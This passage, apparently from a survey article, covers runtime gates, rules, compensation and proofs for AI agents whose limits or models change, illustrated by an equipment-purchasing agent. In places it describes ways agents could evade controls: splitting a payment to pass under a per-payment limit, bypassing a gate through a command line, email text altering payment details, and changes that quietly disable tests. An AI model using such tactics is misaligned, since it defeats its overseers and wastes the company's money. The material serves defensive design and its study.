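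Human approvals need the same treatment. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) ties each approval to the exact versions of the rule, component and action that the reviewer saw. If any of these changes before the agent acts, the approval lapses. In 18 test sequences that Zabolotnii wrote, a simpler design that kept approvals after such changes made the right decision in only 13.

### A payment interrupted by a lower limit

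Suppose an agent buys equipment for a company and may spend up to $5,000 on each order without approval. It orders a $4,000 machine and pays a $1,500 deposit. When it sends the remaining $2,500, the bank's computer returns an error. Before anyone investigates, the company lowers the limit to $2,000 per order and replaces the agent's language model.

The company may have spent either $1,500 or $4,000 on the order. If the new model treats the payment as failed and sends it again, the supplier could receive $6,500 for a $4,000 machine. If it treats the payment as complete, the supplier may never get the balance. The new model might also get around the $2,000 limit by splitting the $2,500 balance into two payments of $1,250, each of which passes a check on single payments. The gate therefore has to add up everything spent on the order.

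The order resembles the vehicle parked 3 m from the obstacle, because it may be outside the new limit the moment that limit begins. The vehicle could back away, but the agent cannot withdraw money from the supplier's account. So the transition requirement has to say what happens to orders that are already under way. One possible clause is

□(hotSwap → (¬pay W (settled ∧ NewStarted)))

Here "pay" means sending money for this order, and "settled" means the bank has confirmed what happened to the $2,500. After the handover, the agent may not pay until the $2,500 is settled and the new limit is in force.

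A second clause protects the supplier:

(ordered → ◇(paid ∨ referred)) W stopOld

For every order placed before the old limit ends, the agent must eventually pay in full or refer the case to a named person. A requirement for an agent should contain only duties the agent can carry out by itself. This one doesn't include the machine's arrival because the supplier controls that, so no policy could guarantee it.

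The switchover could then run as follows:

1. The gate blocks further payments on the order, and the operator cancels the old model's access keys so that a delayed request cannot slip through.
2. The harness looks up the $2,500 payment at the bank by its reference number. If the bank has no such service, a person has to check the account.
3. The operator records the result and the total spent in a ledger outside the language model's memory.
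4. The new limit starts, and old approvals lapse.
5. The new model takes over with new keys, and the gate enforces the limit using the ledger.

If the bank made the payment, the order is complete and the agent has nothing more to pay. If it did not, paying the balance would bring the order to $4,000, which needs a person's approval under the new limit. The agent should therefore not pay in either case, and the gate can enforce this before anyone knows whether the bank made the payment. The person who receives the case still has to act in time, since the supplier may keep the deposit if the balance is late.

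Some banks refuse to carry out a second request with the same reference number, which makes it safe to send the payment again. If the bank does not do this, the company cannot make resending safe by keeping better records. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents* notes this about outside services in general.

The limit must also be stored where the language model cannot change it. The agent's notes may still contain the old figure of $5,000 long after someone has edited its instructions. If the gate and, ideally, the bank account use the new figure, an outdated note leads only to a refused payment.

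### Holding back and compensating

It would be simpler to prevent half-finished tasks. Databases do this with transactions, in which either every change takes effect or none does. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. The task counts as complete only if it meets its conditions and preserves the stated rules. Otherwise, the system reverses the task's effects or compensates for them.

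*Cordon* (2026) describes a way to do this by holding back everything that would affect the outside world. The agent works on local copies while its messages and payments wait in a queue. The system then checks the whole task and either releases or discards the queue. If the equipment agent had queued both payments this way, the lower limit would have stopped both. But this only works if the task can continue without a reply. For example, a supplier who wants a deposit before confirming the price will not confirm it while the deposit is queued.

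Once an action has affected the outside world, the only remaining option is a compensating action, such as asking for a refund. The refund may fail or cost something itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions beforehand by whether anyone can compensate for them, and requires explicit permission for those that nobody can compensate for. In its scheme, permission to take an action based on a condition includes permission to compensate for that action if the condition later becomes false. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead treats compensation as a separate action that needs its own permission.

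The second approach is safer after an amendment. Under the first, lowering the limit could authorise the agent to cancel every open order over $2,000, and the company might lose all the deposits. The language model should not choose the compensating action either. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for using prompts to find the action that undoes each step, since a model can invent one that does not exist.

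Few agent systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works and found 27 that provide some way to roll back. It found none that tests how well an agent reverses its outside effects after its authority has lapsed, the situation the equipment agent is in.

### Rules checked before each tool call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for rules that a program enforces while an agent runs. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In one example, an agent that is about to transfer money must ask the user first if the recipient is not a family member. The response can also be to stop, to take a fixed action, or to have the language model reconsider, although the last relies on the component that the rule is meant to control.

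For the equipment agent, the trigger would be a payment, the condition would be an order total above $2,000, and the response would be a request for approval. Changing the limit means changing one number, which is much easier than computing a new certified set.

AgentSpec was tested on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran code in response to risky instructions. Across 25 types of risk, it tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. In two of the types, which accounted for 58 attempts, the programs did not contain the expected fault. Excluding those two types, the rules flagged 91% of attempts.

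The second agent controlled a household robot in scenarios with ten types of hazard. It carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without rules and none with them. The rules also lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. In the third test, a self-driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios. For the code agent, checking a rule's condition took under 3 ms on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a task.

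These are good results for anticipated risks. For the first test, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the figures are weak evidence of how the rules would handle new ones. Rules written by a language model caught 87.26% of the risky code but prevented only five of the eight traffic violations. One of its driving rules stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres. After an urgent amendment, a model could draft the new rules quickly, but a person should check them before they take effect.

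Zabolotnii's experiments show that safety depends heavily on what the checks can detect. His gate lets an agent change a file only if every mandatory check passes, and it treats an unknown result as a failure. A common alternative adds up risk scores and blocks an action if the total is high enough. With one software vendor's example settings, that method let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked, because a low score on one risk offset a high score on another.

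The strict gate blocked all 63. Then a different company's AI system wrote new test cases without seeing the gate. The gate let through 16 of 62 faults that its checks were supposed to cover. These included passwords hidden in configuration values and changes that quietly switched off software tests. The scoring method, at its best settings, let the same faults through, so combining checks more strictly does not make up for a missing check.

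### The Simplex pattern without a proved fallback

Several 2026 projects replace Simplex's unproved main policy with an agent. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for engineering and space operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules program checks each important one against fixed physical limits, and trusted physics software makes the final decision. The developers report that, on unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the system raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable result from under 1% to 74% in 100 attempts. This result measures usefulness rather than safety.

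The design stays close to the original Simplex because its tasks obey known physics. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has no physics software to check its actions against, so it needs a substitute. Grosvenor and colleagues conclude that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions at all.

He and Yu use a panel of language models instead. Each member reviews a proposed change to a computer system and the evidence for it, then signs its vote. The signature covers the current stage of the system's history, so the vote cannot approve a change at a later stage. A separate program carries out the change only if the votes satisfy a fixed rule. In tests based on 500 scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewer.

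The published rates leave out scenarios that the researchers labelled ambiguous, and those may be the ones where an operator most needs help. The panel's members can also make the same mistakes as each other, because many language models learn from similar data. To reduce this risk, He and Yu require members from different model families, but do not claim to have removed it. An operator who replaces a panel member with a newer model has to measure the panel's errors again.

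Using the Simplex pattern does not by itself provide its formal safety guarantees. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models that advise on industrial equipment, separates an untrusted proposer from an independent judge, as Simplex does, but states that it does not inherit those guarantees. They come from a fallback with a certified set, which a panel of language models lacks.

### What has a proof and what has a measurement

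Some researchers have proved useful properties of the harness instead of the language model. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, present a harness that tracks which data come from untrusted sources. They prove that untrusted data cannot influence results marked as trusted, except by affecting whether a program finishes. A proof assistant has checked the theorem, which covers agents that write their own code. For the equipment agent, such a harness could stop text in a supplier's e-mail from altering the account number for a payment.

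*L3M* (2026) also proves theorems about its harness, which establish what a tool call can do but not whether the model should have made it. The proofs depend on the operating system, a few small programs and the language model provider's service.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses a similar approach to preserve rules when several agents change the same records. Suppose two agents share a budget with $2,000 left. Each correctly finds that the balance is sufficient and spends $1,500, so together they overspend by $1,000. This can easily happen during a switchover if the old model is finishing its tasks while the new one starts new ones.

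| Work | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and Gordon | Machine-checked proof about the flow of untrusted data | Whether an action based on trusted data is wise |
| *L3M* | Proof of what tool calls can do | Whether the model should make a call |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec | Tests on three kinds of agent | Risks that no rule describes |
| He and Yu | Tests of the panel; a program can check that the votes are valid | Ambiguous changes and shared mistakes |
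| Zabolotnii | Proof of when two ways of combining checks agree; tests on constructed cases | Faults that no check detects |

The proofs still hold when the operator replaces the language model, because they don't depend on any assumptions about it. The measurements may no longer hold, because a new model may attempt actions that AgentSpec's rules don't mention, even though AgentSpec checks the same conditions whichever model is running. An operator should therefore repeat the tests after replacing the model, but needs to recheck the proofs only if the harness has changed too.

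The meaning of "guarantee" also varies between papers. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for separate certified layers around language-model agents and defines a guarantee as a limit on the probability of failure rather than a proof that failure cannot happen. Such a limit can be useful, but it depends on the tasks and models that produced the data behind it.

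### How far a gate can go

Supporters of gates can point out that much of the harm an agent might do passes through a few narrow actions. A spending limit, for example, is one inequality over a ledger, so the gate can enforce it without a model of the supplier, the market or the language model's reasoning. Wan and colleagues, who worked out when engineers may replace a policy behind a gate, say gates are attractive because learned components change too often to recertify the whole system each time. If the gate is sound, it bounds the equipment agent's overspending as firmly from the first day of a new model as it did under the old one.

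The objection is that people want agents for tasks that nobody can reduce to such conditions. No formula defines "Keep our suppliers happy", and an agent can ruin a business relationship with e-mails that each pass every check. An agent with access to a command line can do almost anything, so a list of forbidden commands will always have gaps, as in He and Yu's example of the deleted backups. Zheng and colleagues do not expect a proof to cover an open-ended AI model, and want independent checks only where people can state formally what counts as correct.

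Both sides are right about different actions, and one agent may perform both kinds, so an operator can sort the agent's tools accordingly. Payments, deletions and changes to access rights can go through a gate with fixed rules, which the operator can test before the new model arrives. For free-form messages, the operator has to rely on tests, human review and a staged release, and evidence builds up slowly. If the agent could use a general tool, such as a command line, to get around the gate, the operator should remove that tool or restrict it to an isolated copy of the system.

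The sorting also helps the operator decide what to do with tasks under way. If the old model is being retired only because a better one exists, it can finish its current tasks behind the new gate while its successor takes the new ones. This is much like a network update in which each packet follows one set of rules from entry to exit. If the operator is withdrawing the old model because it behaved badly, it should make no further tool calls. A person or the new model then has to continue from the ledger, and some half-finished tasks will cost money however they end.
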